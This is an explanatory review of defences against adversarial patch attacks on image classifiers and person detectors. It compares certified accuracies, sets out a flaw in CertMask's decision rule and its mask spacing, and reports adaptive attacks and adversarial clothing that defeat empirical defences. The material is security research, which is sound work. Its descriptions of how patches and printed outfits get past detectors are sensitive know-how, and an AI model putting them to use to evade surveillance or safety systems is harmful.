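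Zhou and colleagues also ran real attacks, and with 32-by-32 patches on ImageNet they could fool the one-mask rule on almost every image that it had not certified. So the extra images that HiCert certifies are ones on which an attacker can beat the one-mask rule. In one ImageNet test, HiCert caught every successful patch on 94% of the images, and the one-mask rule did so on 67.2%. But this comparison has the same weakness as certified accuracy, because a detector that always raised the alarm would score 100%.

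### Does CertMask recover the correct label?

CertMask would lead the recovery list by more than ten points. Lyu and colleagues, who presented it at AAAI 2026, report a certified accuracy of 75.5% for 2% patches, compared with PatchCleanser's 62.1%. They use one round of masks, placed so that a fixed number $k$ of them (6 in the main tests) hides any possible patch.

When the answers disagree, the system returns the label that appears exactly $k$ times, or the most common label if no label does. The idea is that the $k$ masks covering the patch will give the correct label, while the patch corrupts the answers under all the other masks.

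The conference paper omits its proofs. In an extended version, Lyu and colleagues prove four theorems, which establish when a mask fully hides a patch, how many masks are needed to hide every possible patch along one axis, how many are needed to do so $k$ times in two dimensions, and that one of their layouts uses at most twice the minimum number of masks. All four concern only geometry, not the classifier's answers, so none shows that the decision rule returns the correct label.

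We can test the rule by hand as PatchCleanser's proof does, by assuming the network is right whenever a mask hides the patch and letting the attacker choose all the other answers. The simplest version has $k = 1$. In the earlier example of an otter picture with four masks, A hides the patch and gives otter, B and C give seal, and D gives beaver. Otter and beaver each appear once, so the rule cannot choose between them. PatchCleanser needs its second round of masks for this situation.

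The same problem occurs with $k = 6$. For 2% patches, CertMask uses 1,176 masks. Suppose six of them hide the patch and give otter, the attacker makes exactly six others give seal, and the remaining 1,164 give beaver. Two labels appear exactly six times, and Lyu and colleagues don't say which one the system returns. The attacker can also avoid the tie by making a seventh mask give otter. Only seal then appears exactly six times, so the system returns seal as its certified answer.

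A different way of counting the votes would not help. Suppose the network labels an otter photograph and a seal photograph correctly under every mask, and two patch positions, A and B, are far enough apart that no mask hides both. The attacker patches the otter photograph at A. The six masks that hide A still give otter, and the attacker makes the six that hide B give seal and all the rest give beaver. The attacker could produce the same 1,176 answers by patching the seal photograph at B. Any rule that uses only these answers must return the same label for both photographs, so it will be wrong about at least one.

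A real patch might not be able to steer hundreds of predictions so precisely, but a certificate requires proof that it can't, and the paper contains no such proof.

The attacker may not need much precision anyway, because the masks are spaced slightly wrong. A 48-pixel mask hides a 32-pixel patch completely if the patch starts between 0 and 16 pixels after the mask does, which gives 17 possible columns, but the spacing formula assumes 16. If the masks start on whole pixels, some patch columns therefore lie under four masks instead of three, and some rows under three instead of two. At more than a quarter of all positions, 8, 9 or 12 masks hide the patch. At one of these positions, the attacker only has to get the same wrong label under all the other masks, and the system then returns that label as the most common. Making the masks one pixel narrower would fix the spacing, but not the tie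 or the problem of the two photographs.

### What CertMask's 75.5% probably measures

Lyu and colleagues define certified accuracy as the share of images for which a procedure verifies that no patch can change the prediction, but they do not specify the procedure. Their results appear to be the share of images that the network labels correctly when each mask is applied on its own, which is the condition for certified detection.

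The score is close to the 74.3% and 74.6% at the top of the detection list. CertMask's masks are 48 pixels wide instead of PatchCleanser's 64, so each hides 4.6% of the image instead of 8.2%. This makes each prediction easier, though many more predictions have to be correct.

Certified accuracy also falls as $k$ increases, as expected. With 3% patches, it is 78.6% for $k = 1$ and 74.0% for $k = 6$. By the paper's formula, raising $k$ from 1 to 6 increases the number of masks from 196 to 1,080, and more masks mean more chances for a wrong answer. Lyu and colleagues say that a larger $k$ strengthens the guarantee, but the test above fails for every value of $k$.

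The clearest sign is their alternative layout, which repeats every mask six times in the same place and gets exactly the same scores as $k = 1$, with 82.0% clean accuracy and 78.6% certified accuracy. An ordinary classifier always gives the same answer for the same masked image, so the repetitions add no information. They also make the rule useless, because every label's count becomes a multiple of six, and a wrong label that appears under one distinct mask is counted exactly six times.

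If this reading is right, the CertMask scores are still valid for a detector that raises an alarm whenever the masked predictions disagree. They should then be compared with the 74% scores on the detection list, and the 13-point lead over PatchCleanser disappears. The paper's clean accuracy of 84.5% would also need recalculating, because that figure doesn't count such alarms as errors.

There seems to be no published reply or correction. Two related papers from late 2026, on MRCert and on traffic signs, discuss masking defences without mentioning CertMask. In the MRCert paper, Zhou and colleagues treat PatchCURE as the best masking defence available. These omissions prove nothing about CertMask, but they leave it without independent confirmation.

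The claim about speed is doubtful as well. Lyu and colleagues say that the number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of masks in CertMask, and to its square in PatchCleanser. This is true in the worst case, but the two defences use very different numbers of masks. With six-fold coverage, split into three masks across and two down, CertMask needs

$$\left\lceil \frac{3 \times 224}{48-32} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{2 \times 224}{48-32} \right\rceil = 42 \times 28 = 1{,}176$$

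predictions for every image, attacked or not. PatchCleanser usually needs little more than 36 and never more than 666, and its faster variant needs at most 71. At 16.7 milliseconds per prediction, the time that PatchCleanser's developers measured for their transformer, 1,176 predictions one after another would take about 20 seconds. For 1% patches, where CertMask's masks are 32 pixels wide, the formula gives 3,060 masks.

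### Three scores from one network

Sometimes two certified accuracy figures rest on sound proofs that guarantee different things. Zhou and colleagues tested PatchCURE and MRCert on the same kind of transformer, with 32-by-32 patches on 224-by-224 ImageNet images. Both systems have a clean accuracy of about 81%.

| System and guarantee | Masks applied at once in the check | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
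| PatchCURE: every patched version gets the correct label | 2 | 53.4% |
| MRCert: the same guarantee, from a system that can also certify images already carrying a patch | 3 | 39.5% |
| MRCert: every patched version gets the correct label and its own certificate | 4 | 15.6% |

MRCert can certify an image whose patch has already fooled the underlying network, and PatchCURE cannot. This stronger guarantee is why MRCert's certified accuracy is 15.6%, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE. A ranking by certified accuracy would hide this difference and make MRCert look like the worse defence.

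Zhou and colleagues also tested MRCert on 500 photographs that they had attacked with patches. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, it returned the correct label with a certificate for 24.8% of them. This is higher than the 15.6% because it covers one attack per image rather than every possible attack.

Certified accuracy also depends on which images are included in the denominator. With 16-by-16 patches, MRCert certified 44.2% of all patched images but only 35.1% of those whose patch had fooled the network. With 32-by-32 patches, the two figures are the same because every patch had fooled the network.

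### A checklist

Before comparing two certified accuracies, it helps to work through these questions:

1. Do both figures describe the same guarantee? A recovery score, a detection score, a top-5 score and a score for images already carrying a patch all answer different questions. Xiang and colleagues warn that their own recovery and detection scores are "not directly comparable".

2. Does the proof cover the decision rule? To check, assume the network is right whenever the patch is hidden, and let the attacker choose every other answer. If the system can still return a wrong label without an alarm, the figure is not a certified accuracy.

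3. Are the dataset, the input size and the patch size in pixels the same? A percentage alone can hide a difference of resolution. It also matters whether one system produced the scores at all patch sizes or whether the defender rebuilt it for each.

4. Does clean accuracy count false alarms as errors? If one paper counts them and the other doesn't, the false-alarm rate is enough to convert. A detector that labels 82.5% of images correctly and raises an alarm on 16.0% of those has a strict clean accuracy of 82.5% × 0.84 = 69.3%.

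5. For detectors, are the false-alarm rates similar? If they aren't, look for other thresholds at which they are. A single pair of certified accuracies says very little when one detector raises three times as many false alarms.

6. Are the network and its training the same? Undefended accuracy is a quick check, though two different networks can happen to match. As the traffic-sign tests by Saxena and colleagues showed, even a very large gap can come from training alone.

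7. How many predictions does each image need, both normally and under attack? As Xiang and colleagues showed with PatchCURE, a defence can often gain speed by giving up some accuracy.

8. How many images did the researchers test? For a score near 60%, the margin of sampling error is about 4 points either way with 500 images, 2 points with 2,000 and 0.4 points with 50,000. PatchCleanser, for example, certified 68.2% of a 500-image sample against 1% patches, but 66.4% of the full ImageNet validation set. The margin does not include the effect of retraining the network, which few of these papers measure.

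## What happens when the patch is not one square of the expected size?

The certified accuracies compared so far assume that the attacker starts with a clean photograph and adds one square patch no larger than the declared size. A real attacker could print a larger sticker, a long, narrow one, or two stickers, and the photograph given to the classifier may already include whatever was added.

### A patch larger than the declared size

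A masking defence needs the declared patch size because that size determines the masks. For patches of 32 by 32 pixels on a 224-by-224 image, PatchCleanser's 36 masks are 64 pixels wide and start 33 pixels apart, so every such patch fits inside at least one of them. A 33-pixel patch may not fit inside any of them. If it starts one column before the second mask, it extends one column past the end of the first, so neither hides it completely.

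By the same arithmetic, some mask still hides a 33-pixel patch at 96% of its possible positions and a 48-pixel patch at 33% of them. No mask can hide a 65-pixel patch. Because the attacker chooses the position, a single uncovered position breaks the guarantee, so certified accuracy drops to zero at 33 pixels. Accuracy under real attacks would probably fall more slowly, since a visible strip one pixel wide may do no harm. But the system returns a label as usual, with no sign that the patch was too large.

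Band voting does not have this problem, because its votes do not depend on the declared size. The largest patch an image can withstand depends on its lead in votes. With 19-pixel bands, a lead of 150 votes protects an image from any square patch up to 56 pixels wide, so that image is still safe if the defender expected 32 pixels and the attacker uses 50.

For masking defences, declaring too large a patch size is safer than declaring too small a size. Xiang and colleagues tested overestimates on ImageNet, using a real patch of 32 by 32 pixels and declared areas up to four times as large. PatchCleanser's clean accuracy hardly changed, while its certified accuracy fell gradually. At four times the area, PatchCleanser uses the masks for a 64-by-64 patch. The certification check depends only on the masks, so certified accuracy should match the 46.1% measured for patches of that size, compared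 with 62.1% when the declared size is correct.

Even this result beat every earlier defence in 2021, when the best earlier score was 26.0%. The voting defence ViP has since reached 45.4% without needing an estimate of the patch size. A defender who needs a fourfold margin therefore gains almost no certified accuracy by choosing masking, although clean accuracy is still better (above 80%, compared with 74.1% for ViP).

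A fourfold margin in area is also only a twofold margin in width. If a classifier receives the whole camera frame, a sticker on a sign doubles in width in the image when the car halves its distance to the sign, which uses up the entire margin.

### Long and thin patches

A 5-by-100-pixel strip and a 22-by-22-pixel square each cover about 1% of a 224-by-224 image. The strip does not fit inside the square, so a certificate for the square does not protect against it.

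PatchCleanser can handle other shapes if the defender adds masks for them. One per cent of the image is 502 pixels, and there are thousands of rectangles with at most that many. Xiang and colleagues show that six larger rectangles are enough to contain them all. The taller the patch, the narrower it has to be:

| Height of the patch | Greatest possible width | Rectangle that contains it (height × width) |
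|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 pixels | 224 | 5 × 224 |
| 6 to 12 | 83 | 12 × 83 |
| 13 to 23 | 38 | 23 × 38 |
| 24 to 39 | 20 | 39 × 20 |
| 40 to 84 | 12 | 84 × 12 |
| 85 to 224 | 5 | 224 × 5 |

For example, a patch 13 to 23 pixels high can be at most 38 pixels wide (502/13, rounded down), so it fits inside the third rectangle. The defender builds masks for each of the six rectangles and combines them into one covering mask set. The two-mask proof applies unchanged, but it now requires the classifier to give the right label under every pair of masks from the larger set, including pairs with different shapes.

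On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% for square patches to 49.8% for all rectangular patches. It fell from 92.6% to 82.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.6% to 91.8% on ImageNette.

The size of the masks probably explains most of this. With six positions along each axis, as in the main tests, the mask for a 5-by-224 strip is 41 pixels high and runs the full width of the image. Two such masks can hide 37% of the image, compared with at most 12% for two masks designed for 22-by-22 squares. The defence would also use 156 masks instead of 36 and check 12,246 masked images instead of 666.

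Clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.2% to 85.4%. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the extra masks, because a wrong minority label must pass more second-round tests and the system is therefore less likely to return it.

The six rectangles do not cover every shape of that area. A staircase of 447 pixels from one corner of the image to the opposite corner takes up less than 1% of the image, but the only rectangle that contains the staircase is the whole image.

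For band voting, the direction of a thin patch matters more than its area. A vertical strip 2 pixels wide and 224 high touches only 20 of the 224 vertical bands when each band is 19 pixels wide, so the winning label needs a lead of more than 40 votes to be certified. If the attacker turns the strip on its side, it touches every band and no certificate is possible. Even a horizontal line 94 pixels long and one pixel high makes certification impossible, although it covers only 0.2% of the image.

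This is a failure of the proof, and the attack might still not work. Each band contains at most 19 pixels of that line, which may be too few to change the band's vote. The counting rule doesn't account for this because it treats every touched band as lost. Horizontal bands would have the same weakness against vertical strips. Square blocks treat both directions alike, but they did somewhat worse than bands in the original tests and need far more computation.

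### Networks trained for squares, checked for other shapes

Interval bounds, the method of the first certified defence, can be calculated for a patch of any shape. Chiang and colleagues trained networks for square patches and then calculated new certificates for other shapes with about the same number of pixels. They did this to test whether the training would carry over to those shapes, since a certificate for squares does not cover them.

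| Shape of the patch | MNIST, 4 pixels | MNIST, 16 pixels | MNIST, 25 pixels | CIFAR-10, 4 pixels | CIFAR-10, 16 pixels | CIFAR-10, 25 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 91.6% | 69.4% | 59.7% | 50.8% | 36.9% | 30.3% |
| Parallelogram | 92.3% | 70.2% | 55.2% | 49.8% | 36.3% | 30.7% |
| Diamond | 91.6% | 68.1% | 53.6% | 48.6% | 35.7% | 30.1% |
| Rectangle | – | 55.4% | 50.9% | – | 29.0% | 25.1% |
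| Line | 92.5% | 46.7% | 32.4% | 46.1% | 32.1% | 29.0% |

They call the transfer surprisingly good and put most losses at no more than 5 points on MNIST and 6 on CIFAR-10. This is accurate for compact shapes and for CIFAR-10, but five of the eleven MNIST results fall by more than 5 points, and a 25-pixel line causes a 27-point loss. Such a line nearly spans a 28-pixel image and can cross a whole digit, which may explain the large loss. The rectangle scores look slightly worse than they should, because some rectangles had more pixels than the square and the table gives the worst result among several.

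Chiang and colleagues also dropped the requirement that the pixels be connected. If an attacker can change any $k$ pixels, a unit in the first layer can move by at most the sum of its $k$ largest absolute weights. The remaining layers use the usual interval arithmetic. On MNIST, this certified 90.8% of the images against changes to any four pixels, almost the same as the 91.5% for a 2-by-2 patch. On CIFAR-10, it certified 31.2%. These scores come from a simple fully connected network. With a convolutional network, the MNIST score fell to 75.9%.

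### Two patches

To handle two patches, PatchCleanser treats every pair of masks as a single mask. At least one pair hides both patches, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. But a certificate then requires the classifier to give the right label under every combination of two pairs, which means up to four masks at once. For $K$ patches, a certificate requires the right label with up to $2K$ masks at once.

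The number of combinations grows quickly. With 36 masks, it would be:

| Patches | Predictions in the first round | Distinct masked images to check for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 666 |
| 2 | 666 | 66,711 |
| 3 | 7,806 | 2,391,495 |

At 16.7 milliseconds per prediction, the first round for two patches would take about 11 seconds even on a clean image.

Xiang and colleagues compared two squares of 1% each with one square of 2%, so the attacker controls the same number of pixels in both cases. On 500 images from each dataset, the certified accuracies were:

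| Dataset | One 2% square | Two 1% squares |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 63.2% | 45.8% |
| ImageNette | 95.6% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 76.6% |

Masks have to be larger than the patches they hide, so splitting one patch into two increases the hidden area. The two masks used for one 2% square hide at most 16% of the image, while the four masks used for two 1% squares hide up to 24%. Four separate masks can also hide several distinguishing features at once, such as an animal's head and feet.

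Part of the loss is unavoidable for any recovery defence. With one patch, the pixels outside any two patch regions have to determine the label, and a second patch raises the number of excluded regions to four.

Band voting is also weaker against two patches. Two patches of 22 by 22 pixels can together touch 80 bands, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 160 votes out of 224, compared with 100 for one 32-by-32 patch. If each patch is wider than 37 pixels, the two can touch at least half of the bands, and no certificate is possible.

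Detection is easier to extend, because it needs only one mask per patch. For two patches, HiCert puts two masks on each copy of the image and otherwise applies its usual rule. Zhou and colleagues tested both this and a single rectangular patch of any shape. Certified accuracy stayed within 2% of its usual value in both cases, and false alarms increased modestly.

This stability is less impressive than it sounds, because an image can keep its certificate even if it triggers a false alarm. When extra masks make the network less confident, HiCert raises the alarm more often. The drawback is therefore more false alarms, which already affected almost half of the correctly labelled ImageNet photographs at the threshold used for the main comparisons.

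### Photographs that already carry a patch

A masking defence can try running its check on a new photograph to find out whether the network's label for it is safe. The true label is unknown, so the check tests whether the network gives the same label under every pair of masks as it gives with no mask.

Zhou and colleagues prove that this check always fails on a patched version of a certified photograph if the patch has changed the network's label. Suppose a clean picture of an otter is certified, so the network labels it "otter" under every mask. An attacker then adds a patch that changes the label to "seal". One of the masks hides the patch, and under that mask the network still outputs "otter". Because this differs from the unmasked label, the defence still returns the correct label but cannot certify that it is safe.

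Building the defence for two patches does not help. It would return the right label even if the attacker added a second patch, but its check would still fail, because the check requires all the answers to agree and the first patch already prevents that.

MRCert avoids the problem by using a different check for images that appear to carry a patch. It chooses the label as follows:

1. If the network gives the same label under every pair of masks as it does without masks, return that label.
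2. Otherwise, look for one mask whose label stays the same whichever two masks are added to it. If there is one, return its label.
3. Otherwise, look for two masks whose joint label stays the same whichever two masks are added. If there are such masks, return their label.
4. Otherwise, return the label of the unmasked image.

PatchCleanser tests a candidate mask by adding one more mask, which is not enough if the image might have two patches. The candidate mask could miss both, and the extra mask could hide only one, so the attacker could use the other patch to keep every prediction wrong. Adding two extra masks instead of one can hide both patches.

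If the label came from step 1, MRCert issues a certificate when every set of three masks also gives that label. If it came from step 2, a certificate requires a mask whose label stays the same whichever three masks are added, for a total of four masks.

In the otter example, let A be the mask that hides the patch, and suppose that A passes this test. To see whether the answer is safe, imagine that the attacker adds a second patch somewhere else. Some mask B hides it. With A and B both on, the network sees only clean pixels, and it answers "otter" even if two more masks are added. Each step of the procedure then leads to the same label:

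- **Step 1** can only return "otter", because A and B are one of the pairs it tries.
- **Step 2** can only return "otter", because it tests every candidate mask with A and B added.
- **Step 3** can only return "otter" for the same reason. It always finds at least one suitable pair, namely A and B, so the procedure never reaches step 4.

Therefore, no second patch can change the answer, even one that restores the original pixels. This means MRCert must give the clean photograph the same label.

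The certificate still applies only if the photograph differs from a clean one by at most one patch of the declared size. If MRCert would misclassify the clean otter photograph as a seal, it can also certify "seal" on the patched one.

### What the stronger certificate costs

With 32-pixel patches, as the earlier comparison with PatchCURE showed, MRCert's stronger guarantee lowers certified accuracy considerably. Zhou and colleagues ran the same tests on ImageNet with 16-pixel patches:

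| Guarantee | Masks at once | 16-pixel patch (0.5% of the area) | 32-pixel patch (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE: right label on every patched version | 2 | 63.5% | 53.4% |
| MRCert: right label on every patched version | 3 | 57.8% | 39.5% |
| MRCert: right label and a certificate on every patched version | 4 | 38.7% | 15.6% |

At 16 pixels, MRCert gives the strongest guarantee for 38.7% of the photographs, almost the same as the 39.5% for which it gives the ordinary guarantee at 32 pixels, where the patch has four times the area. At 32 pixels, the strongest guarantee covers less than half as many photographs as the ordinary one.

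The paper's main result is also for 16-pixel patches. After attacks on 500 photographs, the network mislabelled 427. MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 150 of those (35.1%), and PatchCURE for none. With 32-pixel patches, MRCert's figure fell to 24.8%.

MRCert also returns the right label less often than PatchCURE if certificates are ignored. On the attacked photographs, it was right 62.4% of the time at 16 pixels, compared with 67.6% for PatchCURE, and 49.0% of the time at 32 pixels, compared with 62.2%.

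Band voting could already certify patched photographs, using a method that Yatsura and colleagues proposed in 2023. If the winning label still leads by more than $2\Delta$ votes on the patched picture, where $\Delta$ is the number of bands a patch can touch, no further patch can change the result. The first patch may already have reduced the lead by as much as $2\Delta$, so the clean picture needs a lead of more than $4\Delta$. For a 32-pixel patch and 19-pixel bands, that is more than 200 votes out of 224.

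A voting defence that Zhou and colleagues tested in this way gave the strongest guarantee for 30.5% of ImageNet photographs with 16-pixel patches and 12.1% with 32-pixel patches. MRCert's figures were 8.2 and 3.5 points higher, respectively. On CIFAR-10 with 32-pixel patches, the voting defence was slightly ahead, at 28.6% against 28.2%. MRCert has a clearer advantage in clean accuracy, with 81.3% on ImageNet compared with 71.4% for voting.

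PatchCURE would need to use the same four-mask test to certify an image against two patches, so the bottom row of the table also shows how well this network performs against two patches. Zhou and colleagues report that it certifies no images against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or larger. The network's first layers process the image in 14 columns, each 16 pixels wide. A 16-pixel patch can touch 2 columns, a 32-pixel patch 3 and a 48-pixel patch 4. Four masks can therefore remove 8 of the 14 columns for 16-pixel patches, 12 for 32-pixel patches and all 14 for 48-pixel patches.

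## How are defences without a proof tested?

Certificates become rare once the attacker has two patches, or one patch larger than the defender expected. Many researchers therefore build empirical defences, which are designed to make patches fail but come with no proof that they will. The only evidence for such a defence is how well it does against particular attacks, and several that did well in their developers' tests did badly in tests run by others.

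### Four approaches

The most direct approach is to find the patch and remove it. Hayes's digital watermarking defence (2018) searches for dense clusters of pixels that strongly influence the network's output and masks them. Jedi (2023) searches for regions whose pixel values are unusually varied, then fills them in from their surroundings. Other defences use a second network trained to recognise patches. Most of these methods need a threshold for what counts as suspicious, and *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) points out that the best threshold depends on the dataset, the network and the attack. Its detector instead measures how the pattern of strongly active neurons changes over a range of thresholds. The paper reports at least 96.6% detection accuracy on classification tasks, whatever the number of patches.

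Another approach is to smooth or filter the whole image, so that a patch loses its effect wherever it is. Local Gradients Smoothing measures how sharply the image changes around each pixel, converts this to a number $g(x)$, and computes

$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1-\lambda\, g(x)),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Even areas stay as they are, and areas with abrupt changes get darker. Feature Norm Clipping (2021) applies a similar idea inside the network, by capping the size of the features it computes.

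Some defences repair the image with a generative model, usually a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic pictures. DiffPure adds a little noise to the input and uses a diffusion model to remove it, which is meant to remove the attacker's pattern too. It was designed for faint changes to the whole image, and *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024) reports that it struggles with patches. That paper presents DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model to locate the patch and then restore the area it covered. *DisPatch* (2025) regenerates images in a similar way to defend object detectors.

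The fourth approach changes the network instead of the image. During training, the developer repeatedly generates patches that fool the current network and trains it to label the patched images correctly. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, tailored both the content and the position of each patch to the image, because most earlier work had used random or fixed positions. *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches* (2023) learns a distribution of effective positions and trains on samples from it. Training on every position would be very slow. Chiang and colleagues left this kind of training out of their comparison partly because it required too much computation.

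### Cost and patch size

Some empirical defences need little computation. *PatchBlock* (2026) cleans the image on a small device's CPU while the GPU runs the network. SpaNN's computation does not grow with the number of patches, whereas PatchCleanser with 36 masks needs 666 predictions in its first round alone to handle two patches. *IPG* (2025), which presents a way to generate varied patches for training, describes certified methods as typically requiring a lot of computation.

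This argument is weaker than it used to be, since PatchCURE runs almost as fast as an undefended network. Empirical defences can also be slow. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured about 30 seconds per image for PAD, which finds and removes patches. PatchCleanser takes about 0.7 seconds on a classifier, but the two timings come from different tasks and hardware.

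The other advantage of many of these defences is that they need no declared patch size, which helps when a defender can't predict how large a sticker will look in the picture. But developers still tune thresholds and train networks on patches of particular sizes, so a defence may work well only near those sizes.

### Two early defences under adaptive attack

In 2020, Chiang and colleagues tested two defences, Local Gradients Smoothing and digital watermarking. They first ran an attack designed against the network alone and roughly reproduced the good results the developers had reported. They then ran an adaptive attack, which took each defence's cleaning step into account. The table shows accuracy under each attack.

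| Images and patch side | No defence | Smoothing, ordinary attack | Smoothing, adaptive attack | Watermarking, ordinary attack | Watermarking, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 42 pixels | – | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| ImageNet, 52 pixels | – | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| ImageNet, 60 pixels | – | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |
| MNIST, 2 pixels | 80.1% | 90.0% | 60.7% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2 pixels | 25.4% | 31.3% | 24.2% | 43.3% | 20.2% |
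| CIFAR-10, 5 pixels | 0.4% | 22.1% | 0.5% | 59.3% | 15.6% |

The ImageNet patches covered 2%, 3% and 4% of a 299-by-299 image, and the attacker could place them only in the corners. On the smaller MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, the attacker could place patches anywhere. The figures for these two datasets are averages over three networks, with 400 test images from each dataset.

In all three tests with 2-pixel patches, the defended network did worse under the adaptive attack than the undefended one did under the ordinary attack. On MNIST, the defence appeared to add ten points under the ordinary attack, but the adaptive attack turned this into a loss of almost twenty.

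Digital watermarking also shows why clean accuracy should be reported with these figures. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 59.3% under the ordinary attack with 5-pixel patches but only 45.3% on clean images. Chiang and colleagues explain that the defence always removes something from the image, which is likely to be the patch if there is one but is part of the real picture if the image is clean.

Asking developers to try an adaptive attack does not solve the problem. The developers of Local Gradients Smoothing had already reported that it withstood a technique designed to break defences that clean the image first. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the field needed guarantees. Their own certified defence, based on interval bound propagation, guaranteed 24.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5-pixel patches, more than either cleaning method achieved under adaptive attack.

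### What counts as an adaptive test

The standard that Chiang and colleagues applied to patches came from research on faint changes to whole images. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, with full knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the developer then changes the defence, the attack must account for the new version.

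They also recommend running many attacks and counting an image as safe only if it survives all of them. Suppose two attacks each fool 30 of 100 images, with no overlap. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 70%, but an attacker can try both on every image, which lowers the accuracy to 40%.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that other researchers quickly show most proposed defences to be incorrect, and they blamed much of this on the difficulty of testing. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The developers had all attempted adaptive tests, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defences. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, so they argue that adaptive tests cannot be automated.

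*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), which re-tests a defence against faint changes to an image, warns that adaptive attacks can themselves contain bugs. A faulty attack makes a defence look stronger than it is, and a developer hoping for a high score can easily miss this.

### An inconspicuous patch against six classifier defences

Dutta and Zhang also tested their hard-to-notice "toaster" patches, 84 by 84 pixels, on a ResNet-50 protected by each of six defences for classifiers, including Jedi, digital watermarking and DIFFender.

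A patch made with Brown and colleagues' method made the classifier output "toaster" in at most 3% of cases against three of the six defences, and in 33% to 47% against the other three. Dutta and Zhang's patches succeeded in 79% of cases against Jedi, 90% against digital watermarking and more than 98% against the other four.

These patches were not adaptive, because Dutta and Zhang had made them beforehand against the undefended network. An attack designed for each defence would do at least as well. Even against DIFFender, whose developers had reported excellent results under adaptive attacks, Dutta and Zhang's patches succeeded 99.8% of the time.

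The test has limits. Its patch covers 14% of the image, seven times the area of the usual 2% patch, and the attack gets weaker as the patch shrinks. The measure can also make a defence look better than it is, because it counts an attack as a failure whenever the final label isn't "toaster", even if that label is also wrong.

### Eleven defences for object detectors

The broadest comparison tests defences for object detectors, not classifiers. Zheng and colleagues tested nine empirical and two certified defences for detectors that find people in pictures. They used 13 attacks and 11 detectors to make 94 types of patch, then applied these to produce 94,000 images of 416 by 416 pixels. Their main score is average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the people and lower when it makes false reports.

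Under ordinary attacks, the undefended detectors averaged 31%. The nine empirical defences raised this average to between 56% and 77%, with NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard scoring highest. Individual scores varied widely, however. Zmask, for example, averaged 57% but scored 6% in its worst case.

Under adaptive attacks, PAD was largely unaffected, and DIFFender, Zmask and Jedi also held up relatively well. Local Gradients Smoothing and NutNet, the best defence in the ordinary test, were more vulnerable than those four. SAC, which uses a trained network to outline the patch, failed easily. DIFFender lost less than NutNet, but it had the lowest average of the nine defences in the ordinary test.

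Zheng and colleagues attribute the resistance of PAD and DIFFender partly to their complexity or randomness, which makes an effective attack harder to construct. This protection may not last, because someone could find a better attack. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) reports that this has already happened to DiffPure, which, like DIFFender, relies on a diffusion model.

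Empirical defences seem to do better than certified ones on the benchmark. With one patch and the YOLOv3 detector, NutNet scored 87% and the better of the two certified defences scored 69%, compared with 32% without a defence. These scores are against one ordinary attack, so they don't measure the guarantee that a certificate adds. A fair comparison would be between the certified defence's guaranteed score and NutNet's score under the strongest adaptive attack anyone can find.

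NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet protected the detectors better, so accuracy at finding patches is a poor measure of how well a defence protects a detector. Results can also depend heavily on the patches used in training. SAC scored only 4% on one type of patch absent from its training data, but 71% after Zheng and colleagues retrained it on their more varied collection, which also lacked that type. Another defence, Adyolo, improved only from 18% to 22% in the same test.

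### Larger patches and whole outfits

Feature Norm Clipping has no setting for patch size, so it might cope with any size. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World*, tested this on a person detector, Faster R-CNN. They started with the usual patch for such tests, whose side is one-fifth as long as the diagonal of the box around the person, and lengthened the side in steps to 1.5 times its original length, which gives 2.25 times the area. If the diagonal is 200 pixels, the side grows from 40 pixels to 60.

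At the usual patch size, the defended detector had an average precision above 53% against every patch tested, compared with 37% for the undefended one. With larger patches, the defended detector still scored above 60% against those made for the undefended detector. Its score dropped quickly against adaptive patches, and at 1.5 times the usual side length the defence no longer gave any significant benefit. The pattern had 300 by 300 adjustable pixels at every size, so a larger patch covered more area but didn't give the attacker finer control over the pattern.

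The defence looked useful against an adaptive attack with a patch of the usual size, and against a larger patch that was not adaptive. The problem appeared only when the test combined an adaptive attack with a larger patch.

People are unlikely to carry a board that large past a camera, so Zhang and colleagues then tested printed shirts and trousers. They made one outfit using an undefended detector and two defended ones, and filmed two people wearing it. The outfit hid the wearer in 96% of frames without a defence, and in 65% to 98% depending on which of nine defences was used. The patterns cover most of the body, far more than a single square patch, and the results come from person detectors and only two wearers.

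The same experiment shows how much the attacker's knowledge matters. One of the nine detectors had been trained to resist faint changes to images. Clothes made to fool the undefended detector fooled this one in 5% of frames, while clothes made to fool this one succeeded in 77%.

### Patches only in the corners

In *Filtered-ViT*, Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025) added a filter to band voting with a vision transformer. The filter replaces each pixel with a kind of weighted median of its neighbours, and is meant to suppress several patches at once. They tested the defence on ImageNet with one to four patches, always in the corners of the image. They chose corners partly because the defence is also meant for medical scans, where flaws often appear near the edges.

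With four patches of 1% each, Filtered-ViT had what its paper calls a robust accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 31.2% for Smoothed ViT. The lead was about 9 points with one, two or three patches of that size. With a single patch, the lead shrank as the patch grew, and at 4% the scores were almost equal, at 36.7% and 35.3%.

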